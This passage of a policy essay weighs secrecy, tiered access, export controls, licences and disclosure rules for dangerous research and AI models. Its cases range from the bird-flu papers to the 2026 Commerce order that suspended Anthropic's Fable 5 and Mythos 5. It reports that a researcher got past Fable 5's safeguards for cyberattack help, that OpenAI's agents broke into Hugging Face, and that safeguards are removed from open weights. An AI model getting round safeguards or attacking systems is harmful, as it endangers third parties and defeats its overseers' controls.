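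*Science* published Fouchier's paper in June 2012. For about seven months, the dispute had kept the details from most readers, including laboratories that might have looked for the same mutations in wild viruses. Fouchier had already announced the main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so a skilled virologist knew throughout that the experiment could work. Nobody has publicly reported any misuse of the papers.

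### The botulinum sequence

Two years later, Californian public-health scientists withheld, on their own initiative, the genetic sequence for what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. They had found it in a patient who survived, and existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralise it. Scientific American reported that they would not release the sequence until someone developed an antidote. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors deposit sequences in a public database.

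Casadevall and colleagues praised the decision to report the toxin but withhold its sequence, because it informed doctors without giving a skilled person the means to produce the toxin. But they asked which scientists would be considered responsible enough to see the sequence, how anyone would confirm the findings, who would preserve the data, and when the secrecy would end.

The lack of answers soon caused problems for people working on defenses against botulinum. NPR (2014) reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention first asked for the bacterial strain in 2011 but did not receive it until January 2014. Other botulinum experts also tried to get it and failed. A researcher at the US Army's infectious-disease institute said that having the information two years earlier would have given them a head start.

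Another group, which included CDC researchers, found that existing antitoxin against type A could neutralise the toxin, according to CIDRAP News. This undercut the main reason for secrecy. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration and a German medical school published the bacterium's genome in December 2014, about 14 months after the original papers (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014, *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060*). The fears had some basis, though, as *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that antitoxins neutralised this toxin between 20 and more than 500 times less efficiently than the reference toxins.

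In this case, one laboratory held the only known strain, so secrecy could probably have stopped even a capable misuser, unless they stole the strain. But secrecy also delayed the tests that showed a treatment already existed and secrecy was no longer needed. There is no sign that any would-be poisoner wanted the sequence.

### The horsepox paper and the next journal

A hazardous paper can be published as long as one journal accepts it. In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. This suggested that a skilled laboratory could make smallpox in a similar way, even though only two laboratories officially hold the virus. Two journals rejected the team's paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018.

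*PLOS ONE*'s committee on dual-use research reviewed the horsepox paper and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists horsepox, the H5N1 papers and the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus among the disputed cases in which reviewers eventually favoured publication.

The refusals kept readers from the full method for some months, but Evans had described the successful synthesis to a World Health Organization committee, and the press had reported it in 2017. Scientists had also built the much smaller poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002. An experienced poxvirus laboratory could have learned a good deal from the news alone, though an amateur could do little with either report.

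An author who keeps trying will probably find a willing journal, just as a finding that many teams hold will probably become public. If each journal independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing a paper, the author's chance of acceptance is 20 per cent after trying one journal, 67 per cent after five and almost 99 per cent after twenty. Real journals share reviewers and norms, so their decisions are not independent, and a policy common to all of them would be harder to get round.

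Authors can also post a paper online without going through a journal. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* cites a study in which only 68 per cent of preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, screened them at all before posting. Not all of those checks covered dual-use hazards. Journal review therefore mainly affects authors who need a particular journal's prestige or accept its judgement.

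### What is known about readers with bad intent

Debates about these papers usually assume that terrorists read scientific literature, but direct evidence is scarce. Some of the best comes from an al-Qaeda computer that a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled in 2001. In a 1999 memo found on it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, argued for chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make.

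The memo supports Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard, because a public warning, not a laboratory method, impressed al-Zawahiri. It is one man's account of his own interest, so it cannot show how often warnings have this effect. But it counts against how officials handled the H5N1 dispute. They spent months publicly describing a paper as a possible weapon and then let it appear in full.

Al-Qaeda then recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who looked for anthrax and equipment in Europe, and later a Malaysian with a biology degree. As far as investigators could tell, neither obtained a strain suitable for an attack before the American invasion of Afghanistan ended the project. Both were determined and could read the published science, but like the members of Aum Shinrikyo, they lacked things that a journal could not have supplied.

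The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the source of the anthrax. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had expertise and official access to a laboratory, so no restriction on journals would have affected him.

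### Tiered access and the protein-design paper

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper under the kind of controlled access that the NSABB had asked for 13 years earlier. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) examined the software that DNA companies use to check orders against known dangerous genes. The researchers, led from Microsoft, asked whether AI could redesign a harmful protein so that the software would no longer recognize its gene but the protein might still work.

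Researchers used openly available AI tools to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the sequences through four screening programs without making any of the proteins. The programs often missed the variants, so the researchers worked confidentially with the programs' developers to improve them before publishing. The improved programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to remain functional.

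The published paper describes the weakness, the general approach and the overall results. The researchers gave the hazardous data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, which sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants must state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Those approved sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

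This arrangement addresses most of the questions that Casadevall and colleagues raised about the botulinum sequence. Other scientists can check the work if a named committee approves them. IBBIS can release material that no longer seems dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the service running. No government had to classify anything, and the authors did not have to judge each request themselves.

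The withheld files are most useful to someone who could misuse a list of sequences but could not easily produce and test one. They matter less to an experienced protein designer, because the design tools are public and the paper confirms that the approach can work, though the designer would still lose some time by not knowing which variants had escaped detection. The improved screening software affects both, but only when they order from a company that screens.

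Tiered access also becomes riskier as more people receive the material. Suppose each approved user has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, whether through malice, carelessness or theft. The chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with 10 users and about 39 per cent with 50. A confidentiality agreement may make honest users more careful, but it cannot retrieve a leaked file. A committee that checks credentials could well approve a malicious insider, while one that is too strict would repeat the botulinum delay by keeping out people who could build defences.

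### Hazardous data in biological AI models

Some developers of biological AI withhold data from the model instead of from readers. In February 2025, the non-profit Arc Institute released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, with open weights, so anyone can download and modify it. The developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and they reported that the model performed poorly on such viruses. The company EvolutionaryScale also removed viral and toxin sequences from the training data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

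Leaving the genomes of dangerous viruses out of a model's training data means that a person who can only run the released model gets little help with those viruses. Vaccine researchers get less help too. Later tests suggest that someone with suitable data and the skill to train an open model further can overcome this protection. Much of that data is easy to find because public databases still offer the genomes.

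Proposals made in 2026 would restrict the most dangerous data before they reach those databases. In February, researchers writing in *Science* suggested five "biosecurity data levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would remain open, and the strictest controls would apply to a small amount that could teach a model how changes to a virus affect dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads. Approved researchers could work with such data in secure computing systems. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* similarly recommends that institutions review low-risk projects quickly and assess high-consequence work more fully.

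Tiered access works best for data that do not yet exist or that few laboratories hold, because it cannot remove sequences that people have already downloaded. New measurements of a virus's traits take skilled work and a suitable laboratory, so withholding them could stop someone who has plenty of computing power but no access to pathogens. It would do much less against a state with its own virology programme. Countries would also have to apply the same level of control, since a single open database abroad could supply everyone.

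The United States has been changing the rules such a system would depend on. A broader policy on dual-use research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days and to pause federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or better at spreading. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. The order also called for revised rules on screening DNA purchases.

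The order relies mainly on funding penalties and does not forbid anyone to publish. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. That would seriously hurt a university, but the penalty has no force against a privately funded company or a foreign laboratory that receives no American money. To address part of this gap, the order called for a strategy, including possible legislation, to cover research without federal funding.

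## Export licences and licence terms on models

An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier to get one before submitting his bird flu paper. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses most exports of dual-use technology, which has both civil and military uses.

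A researcher can need an export licence without sending anything abroad. American rules cover "technology", the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and explaining it to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign, so the rule mostly affects students, visiting scholars and employees on temporary visas.

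In 2008, a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, partly for letting two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, work on an Air Force project on plasma devices for drones. A university official had warned him about the export rules. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

### The exemptions for open research

Most academic research is exempt from these rules. BIS does not control information that the public can already get and share freely. It also exempts fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish. This exemption follows National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the 1985 directive that also leaves biologists free to publish unclassified work. According to lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal news site, universities can generally do such research even with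 nationals of countries of concern, as long as the researchers intend to publish and accept no restrictions for commercial or security reasons.

The exemptions depend on how openly researchers share a finding, regardless of how dangerous it is. A scientist usually needs no licence to post a method online for the whole world, but she may need one to show it to a single visiting student if she has agreed with a sponsor to keep it secret. The plan to send the removed bird flu details only to selected scientists had the same problem, because it limited who could see them.

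Export rules can hinder safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk from those weapons. This could happen through the deemed-export rule, under which a company that tests whether its AI model can explain how to make a listed pathogen may need a licence before a foreign employee can read the answers.

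American politicians have become less willing to accept the exemption for fundamental research. In February 2026 two congressional committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who also held a post at a Chinese research centre on the US list of restricted organisations. About 58 of the professor's co-authored papers acknowledged Department of Energy support, and 31 of those were joint work with the Chinese centre. A bill introduced in 2025 would deny federal money for fundamental research done with Chinese universities that support defence work. Another proposal would have made universities track some researchers after they left and report their later work for certain foreign organisations, but Congress left it out of its latest defence act.

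These measures mostly work through grants and reporting duties, and NSDD-189 remains in force. They also address collaboration rather than publication. Anyone in China could read the Stanford professor's papers, so ending the collaboration would deny the Chinese centre the professor's tacit knowledge and help, but not the published results.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Strong encryption spread around the world in the 1990s, although American law classed it as a munition. Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and gave it to friends in 1991. One of them put it on American computer networks, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

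The controls covered software but not books. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Philip Karn, that he could export a cryptography textbook but needed a licence for a floppy disk containing the book's code. PGP's supporters used this distinction to export a later version legally. They printed its source code as a set of books, shipped them to Europe, and scanned the pages to recreate the program there.

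Foreign companies were also writing their own encryption. In 1999 a team led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. In 2016 Bruce Schneier and two colleagues found 865 products worldwide, 546 of them foreign. The 1999 count is better evidence about the controls, because the United States had relaxed most of them by 2016. Both surveys show that a determined buyer could get encryption from outside the United States, but neither measured how many people used the foreign products.

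Most people used what came with their computer, and there the controls had a large effect. American companies could easily export only weak encryption, so Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values:

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

A machine that tested a million keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 13 days. It would take about 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to break a message encrypted by the 40-bit export version of Netscape in eight days. As a compromise, the international version of Lotus's office program Notes used 64-bit keys but gave the National Security Agency (NSA) 24 of the bits, which left the agency 40 to guess.

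Foreigners who cared about strong encryption could easily get around the weak default. A free Australian program restored Netscape's export browser to full strength. But most people never looked for such a program, and they would have included criminals and officials who were careless about security. For years the controls kept strong encryption out of the software most foreigners used, until the US government loosened the export rules for mass-market products in January 2000.

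The government's export controls denied strong encryption to people who did not try hard to get it, while determined people got it from PGP or a foreign company. This is almost the reverse of what defenders of publication controls usually hope for. The controls may still have been very useful to an agency that collected foreign communications in bulk. How much the agency learned remains secret, so outsiders cannot weigh that gain against what honest users lost.

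Some of that loss came much later. Many web servers kept supporting the weak export keys long after the law changed, in case an old browser needed them. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that let someone who could intercept a connection make a modern browser and a server use those keys. Breaking one 512-bit export key for FREAK cost about $100 in rented computing power. The NSA's website was among those affected. The Logjam researchers could compromise connections to 7 per cent of the million most popular sites that used encryption.

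### Bernstein and Junger

Two academics challenged the encryption controls in court. The rulings did not fully establish that computer code is free speech, though people often cite the cases as proof that it is.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written and a paper about it. Officials told him he would need a licence, and he sued in 1995. By then, the encryption program PGP had been circulating abroad for four years without a licence. A district judge ruled that source code was speech, and in May 1999 two of the three judges on an appeals panel held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. But the full appeals court withdrew that opinion in September so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, and the rehearing never took place.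 A district judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce the rules against Bernstein.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his computer law course. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing code but required a licence for most of the programs in electronic form. In April 2000 an appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court didn't decide whether the export controls violated that protection, and sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had just changed.

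Junger's case produced a ruling, binding in four states, that source code is protected speech, but no binding appeals ruling came out of Bernstein's. Neither case settles how courts should treat a licence for AI model weights, which people cannot read the way they read source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections.

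### Printable guns and intrusion software

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then told the company that it might have exported weapons data without a licence, and the company took the files down. Other people had already put copies on file-sharing sites, where they stayed.

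Defense Distributed spent years in court seeking permission to post 3D-printed gun files that people could still find elsewhere. The government settled with the company in 2018, but several states sued and a federal judge blocked the release. Since 2020, Commerce Department rules have required a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online, even though the exemption for published information would normally cover them. Meanwhile, hobbyists in other countries developed much better designs, and rebels in Myanmar have used one of them.

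The takedown came after publication, so it is a poor test of what a rule could have done beforehand. The first pistol was a single-shot weapon that sometimes broke, and those limits probably did more than the State Department's letter to keep criminals from using it.

Rules on intrusion software, which secretly gets past a computer's protections, did more obvious harm to people who followed them. European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to require export licences for systems that deliver such software and for the technology used to develop it. Security researchers study the same methods to find flaws and fix them.

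When BIS proposed American rules in May 2015, researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign software company or discuss one with a foreign colleague. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a Tokyo hacking contest because it was uncertain about Japan's version of the controls. It had paid researchers there for flaws so that manufacturers could repair them. A British student omitted working attack methods from his dissertation, partly because of uncertainty about the controls. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and the United States did not apply its revised rules until 2022.

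The export controls took longer to affect the spyware companies. Italy gave one of them, Hacking Team, a general licence to export and withdrew it in 2016. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, which had already gone bankrupt, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Governments can find spyware companies and refuse them licences because they have offices, staff and customers, but an anonymous developer who sells attack tools to criminals has no reason to apply for one.

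### The letter on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used an export control to restrict access to particular AI models, apparently for the first time. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A smaller group had access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. (Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared with selected organisations in April, was an earlier model.)

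A researcher at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Officials later said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to lawyers writing on Mondaq. BIS calls this an "is informed" letter because it informs one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says the letter reportedly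 relied on controls meant to keep American products from foreign military intelligence, and that the government published nothing about it in the Federal Register, where agencies announce their rules.

Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A rule that covered only foreigners therefore cut off Americans too.

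Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the reason for the order. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, in which the model is asked to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot check either account.

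In a letter on 26 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to what he called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic could give the model without a licence to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters.

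| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Open to the public | Limited group |
| 12–26 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26–30 June | Still off | Allowed for listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| From 1 July | Open to the public worldwide, with added safeguards | Approved American institutions |

The shutdown hurt people whom nobody suspected of wrongdoing. Axios reported that it weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government because its Canadian teams lost access. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, point out that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad. Some will since have become citizens or permanent residents, so the ban would have covered a smaller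 share, but it could still have kept many engineers from working on their own company's model.

It is much less clear whether the order hindered an adversary. The administration said it was worried about misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Any such agency that was using Fable 5 lost it for about 19 days, even if its officers had posed as Americans, because Anthropic turned the model off for Americans too. But no public report identifies an operation that the order stopped or delayed. If Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same work, an attacker could have switched to one of them.

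Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order mainly drove customers towards foreign models. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that anyone could download it anywhere. Z.ai must have trained the model before the letter arrived, so the order could have affected only the release's timing and marketing. American government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 comparable to a US model released about six months earlier, so it was not an equal replacement.

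The order's most lasting effect on misusers may come from the safeguards Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned. These safeguards apply to every user, whereas the original letter left American criminals as free to use the model as any other citizen. Their value is hard to judge because it isn't clear how they dealt with Amazon's finding. The government might have got them by asking Anthropic, although officials would say that the company had not taken earlier requests seriously.

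The legal basis for the order is also uncertain. Export law assumes that something crosses a border or that a foreigner receives it, but a hosted model stays on the developer's computers while users send it questions. Reddie says experts still dispute whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of challenging the order in court, so the dispute produced no ruling. Its compliance also shows how much power such an order gives the government over a company that depends on its goodwill. The lawyers on Mondaq doubt that the government's voluntary review of new models can be fully voluntary when officials can follow it with an order like this one.

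### Licence terms and the LLaMA leak

Developers can also set licence terms on who may use a model and for what. These terms are a private agreement, so the developer has to find violators and take legal action to enforce them. A company that hosts its model can also close a violator's account, but it can't cut off someone who has downloaded the weights.

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. Meta sent legal notices to some websites that helped people get the files, but it could not get back the copies people had already downloaded.

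Within weeks of the leak, programmers had made the smaller LLaMA models run on ordinary laptops. A Stanford team trained one to follow instructions for less than $600. People without much money or equipment now had a model they could use, and others quickly reduced the skill needed to use it. These people could not have trained LLaMA themselves, so Meta's application process had been a real barrier for them until one person who had the files ignored the licence terms.

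Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that let almost anyone download it but banned military uses. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an earlier Llama model into a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. They had described the tool in a paper that June. Meta said the use was unauthorised and violated its policy, but the company had no practical way to stop it.

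The researchers named the model in their paper, which suggests that Meta's ban did not worry them. The tool's importance is harder to judge because Reuters could not confirm how well it worked. It used a fairly small model and about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta said that an outdated American model hardly mattered to a country spending vast sums on AI. Days after the report, Meta announced that it would let American government agencies and defence contractors use Llama for national security. The Chinese researchers had already used the model without the permission that compliant contractors needed.

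A licence influences people who have something to lose. A large company that wants to sell a product will usually read the terms, because a rival or an investor may ask about them. A state laboratory beyond the reach of American courts has little reason to read them, and an amateur running the model at home is unlikely to get caught breaking them.

Removing safeguards from downloaded weights is also easier than removing them from a hosted model. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Anthropic, by contrast, banned and reported accounts that had used its hosted models in ways that could support biological weapons development.

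But safeguards on hosted models can also stop defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading closed models to examine the attack. The models' safeguards wrongly classified this work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights, partly because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Many of these companies make money from open models or the hardware that runs them.

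### Export controls on open weights

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the first US export controls on AI models, a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted weights that a developer had published, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). A company would therefore have needed a licence to send such weights privately to one foreign customer, but could have published them without one. The Trump administration has not enforced the rule.

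Opponents of tighter controls give two main reasons for keeping the exemption. One Just Security article argues that a licence requirement would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access but do little about foreign risks or misuse at home. Another argues that restricting American open weights would probably not slow China and would send other countries' developers to Chinese models.

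The second argument depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their best models, and they may soon need permission to do so. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that 23 concern AI. The thresholds for models include 10²⁶ computing operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten on certain leaderboards. The consultation was set to run until 15 November, but companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

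The Chinese draft would restrict transfers of the technology but let foreigners use certain hosted services. The American letter of 12 June cut off hosted models while published weights remained unrestricted. Only the Chinese approach could prevent a dangerous model from being copied by anyone, though it is not yet clear whether Chinese officials would treat posting weights online as an export. If they did, and the United States adopted a similar rule, someone in a third country who wanted to misuse a model would have far fewer powerful ones to choose from.

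In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The gun files and the LLaMA leak support the first claim, because neither the State Department nor Meta could get the copies back.

A licence could still have force before a model is released. Only the developer has the weights then, the developer is usually a company that officials can find, and training another model of the same power takes a great many chips. Governments could also restrict the chips themselves, since they can stop a shipment of hardware in a way that they cannot stop a download. Graylin and Rosenwasser object that Chinese models moved closer to American ones during three years of tightening chip controls, but Chinese companies might have caught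 up sooner without the controls.

A licence requirement for releasing models would apply to developers, but it could also stop determined people from misusing a model they can neither train nor steal. It would stop them only until another developer published an equivalent, and developers in countries without the requirement could do that without a licence.

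## Disclosure rules for security flaws and capability findings

Researchers who find a security flaw in popular software cannot reasonably keep it secret forever, because its users stay exposed until somebody fixes it. Disclosure rules therefore determine who learns of a flaw first and how long everyone else waits. OpenAI borrowed this practice in 2019 for its staged release of GPT-2, and governments have since made similar rules for findings about what AI models can do.

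### Coordinated disclosure

Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw privately reports it to the vendor (the company or volunteers who maintain the software) and sets a deadline for making it public. The vendor confirms the flaw, writes a patch and sends it to users, and the finder then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, gives vendors 90 days. If the patch arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days.

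Finders set deadlines because vendors often left privately reported flaws unfixed. Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated in 2010 that once a flaw became public, its vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018.

In most countries, people who find a flaw can legally ignore coordinated disclosure and publish at once, and they may earn far more by selling the flaw to a broker. The practice therefore depends on finders who want the flaw repaired. Their silence still hinders attackers who would otherwise have learned of the flaw from them.

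A patch weakens the secrecy around a flaw even if the finder publishes nothing. Anyone can compare the program before and after the update to see what the vendor changed, which shows where to look for the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the patch a roadmap to the bug. The technique is older than modern AI. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues wrote software that produced working attacks on five Microsoft programs from the patches alone. Because attackers receive the patch along with everyone else, withholding the written details mainly hinders people who lack the skill or tools to analyse the patch.

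### Attacks before and after a flaw becomes public

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) provides the clearest measurement of how attackers use a flaw before and after its disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras used records of the program files downloaded to 11 million Windows computers over four years, which customers of the security company Symantec had agreed to share. For each publicly known flaw they studied, they identified the malicious files that exploited it and searched the records for the first time those files had appeared. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, someone had used it in a "zero-day" attack, against which no patch yet existed.

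They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. Attackers had used the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and one of them for 30 months. But 15 of the flaws each affected at most 102 of the 11 million machines, and eight of those affected three or fewer.

After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by between 2 and 100,000 times, depending on the flaw. Bilge and Dumitras also looked at the other flaws disclosed in those years that attackers eventually used on these machines. Attackers had started using 42 per cent of them within 30 days of disclosure.

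Secrecy did not stop the few attackers who had discovered or bought the flaws, but it probably held back many others, who began attacking only once the flaws were public. Those others would fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", meaning they could exploit a published flaw but were unlikely to find it themselves.

The study counted attacks rather than attackers, however, so some of the growth may have come from the original groups. An attacker who expects a patch has a reason to use a flaw as widely as possible before it loses its value. In the two weeks before one flaw became public in 2011, someone sent the file used to attack the security company RSA to 15 organisations. Bilge and Dumitras also counted downloads before disclosure and anti-virus detections after it, so the exact multiples are unreliable, although this difference could hardly explain a 100,000-fold rise. Their method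 missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts already knew about, including the one used against RSA.

Disclosure also brings the patch and the anti-virus updates that can stop the original attackers, so these figures do not show that permanent secrecy would be safer. A few zero-day victims may also matter more than thousands of later ones if those few include a weapons maker or a power company. Supporters of "full disclosure", which means publishing a flaw even when no patch exists, accept that attacks will increase but expect the danger to make vendors work faster. Bilge and Dumitras note that earlier studies disagreed about whether this trade-off improves security overall.

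### Exploit code and the patch gap

Someone who finds and publishes a security flaw must also decide whether to include exploit code, a program that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. Defenders use this code to check that a patch works and to write rules for detecting attacks, but it also saves attackers from having to write their own.

Studies disagree about how public disclosure of security flaws affects attacks. Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham used alerts from companies' intrusion-detection systems to compare flaws disclosed fully to the public with flaws disclosed in a limited way. They reported in 2015 that full disclosure led to earlier first attacks and spread attacks to more targets, but did not change the total number of attacks. In 2021 the security companies Kenna Security and Cyentia estimated that releasing exploit code early gave attackers a head start of about 47 days.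 But a 2019 study by Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and two colleagues found no clear link between the publication of exploit code and the start of attacks. Only about half of the flaws that attackers used had published exploit code.

People tend to write exploit code for flaws that attackers would want to use anyway, so simply comparing flaws with and without published code overstates how many attacks the code causes. The evidence better supports the conclusion that full details speed up attacks and that many attackers don't need published code.

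The WannaCry worm of 2017 shows that published attack code can do harm even after a patch exists. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw in March. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published code stolen from the NSA that exploited the flaw. In May, the worm used that code to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, although their owners could have installed the patch two months earlier.

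Security researchers call the time between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines install a patch each week. An attacker who needs three weeks to write an exploit will find one machine in eight still exposed:

(1/2)³ = 12.5%

*Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found its model Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. An attacker who needs only a few hours will find nearly all users still exposed. The finding comes from the model's developer, but if it holds, a 30-day delay between releasing a patch and publishing the details will protect users much less than it used to, because anyone with such a model can work from the patch without the details.

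Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates how long after a patch attackers first use a flaw. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means attackers, on average, started before the patch existed. The average covers only exploited flaws, and a few flaws used long before their patches can lower it substantially.

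AI probably did not cause most of that fall. Kutscher (2026) reported in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and blamed most successful intrusions on ordinary human and organisational failures. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. These figures largely predate models that write exploits in hours.

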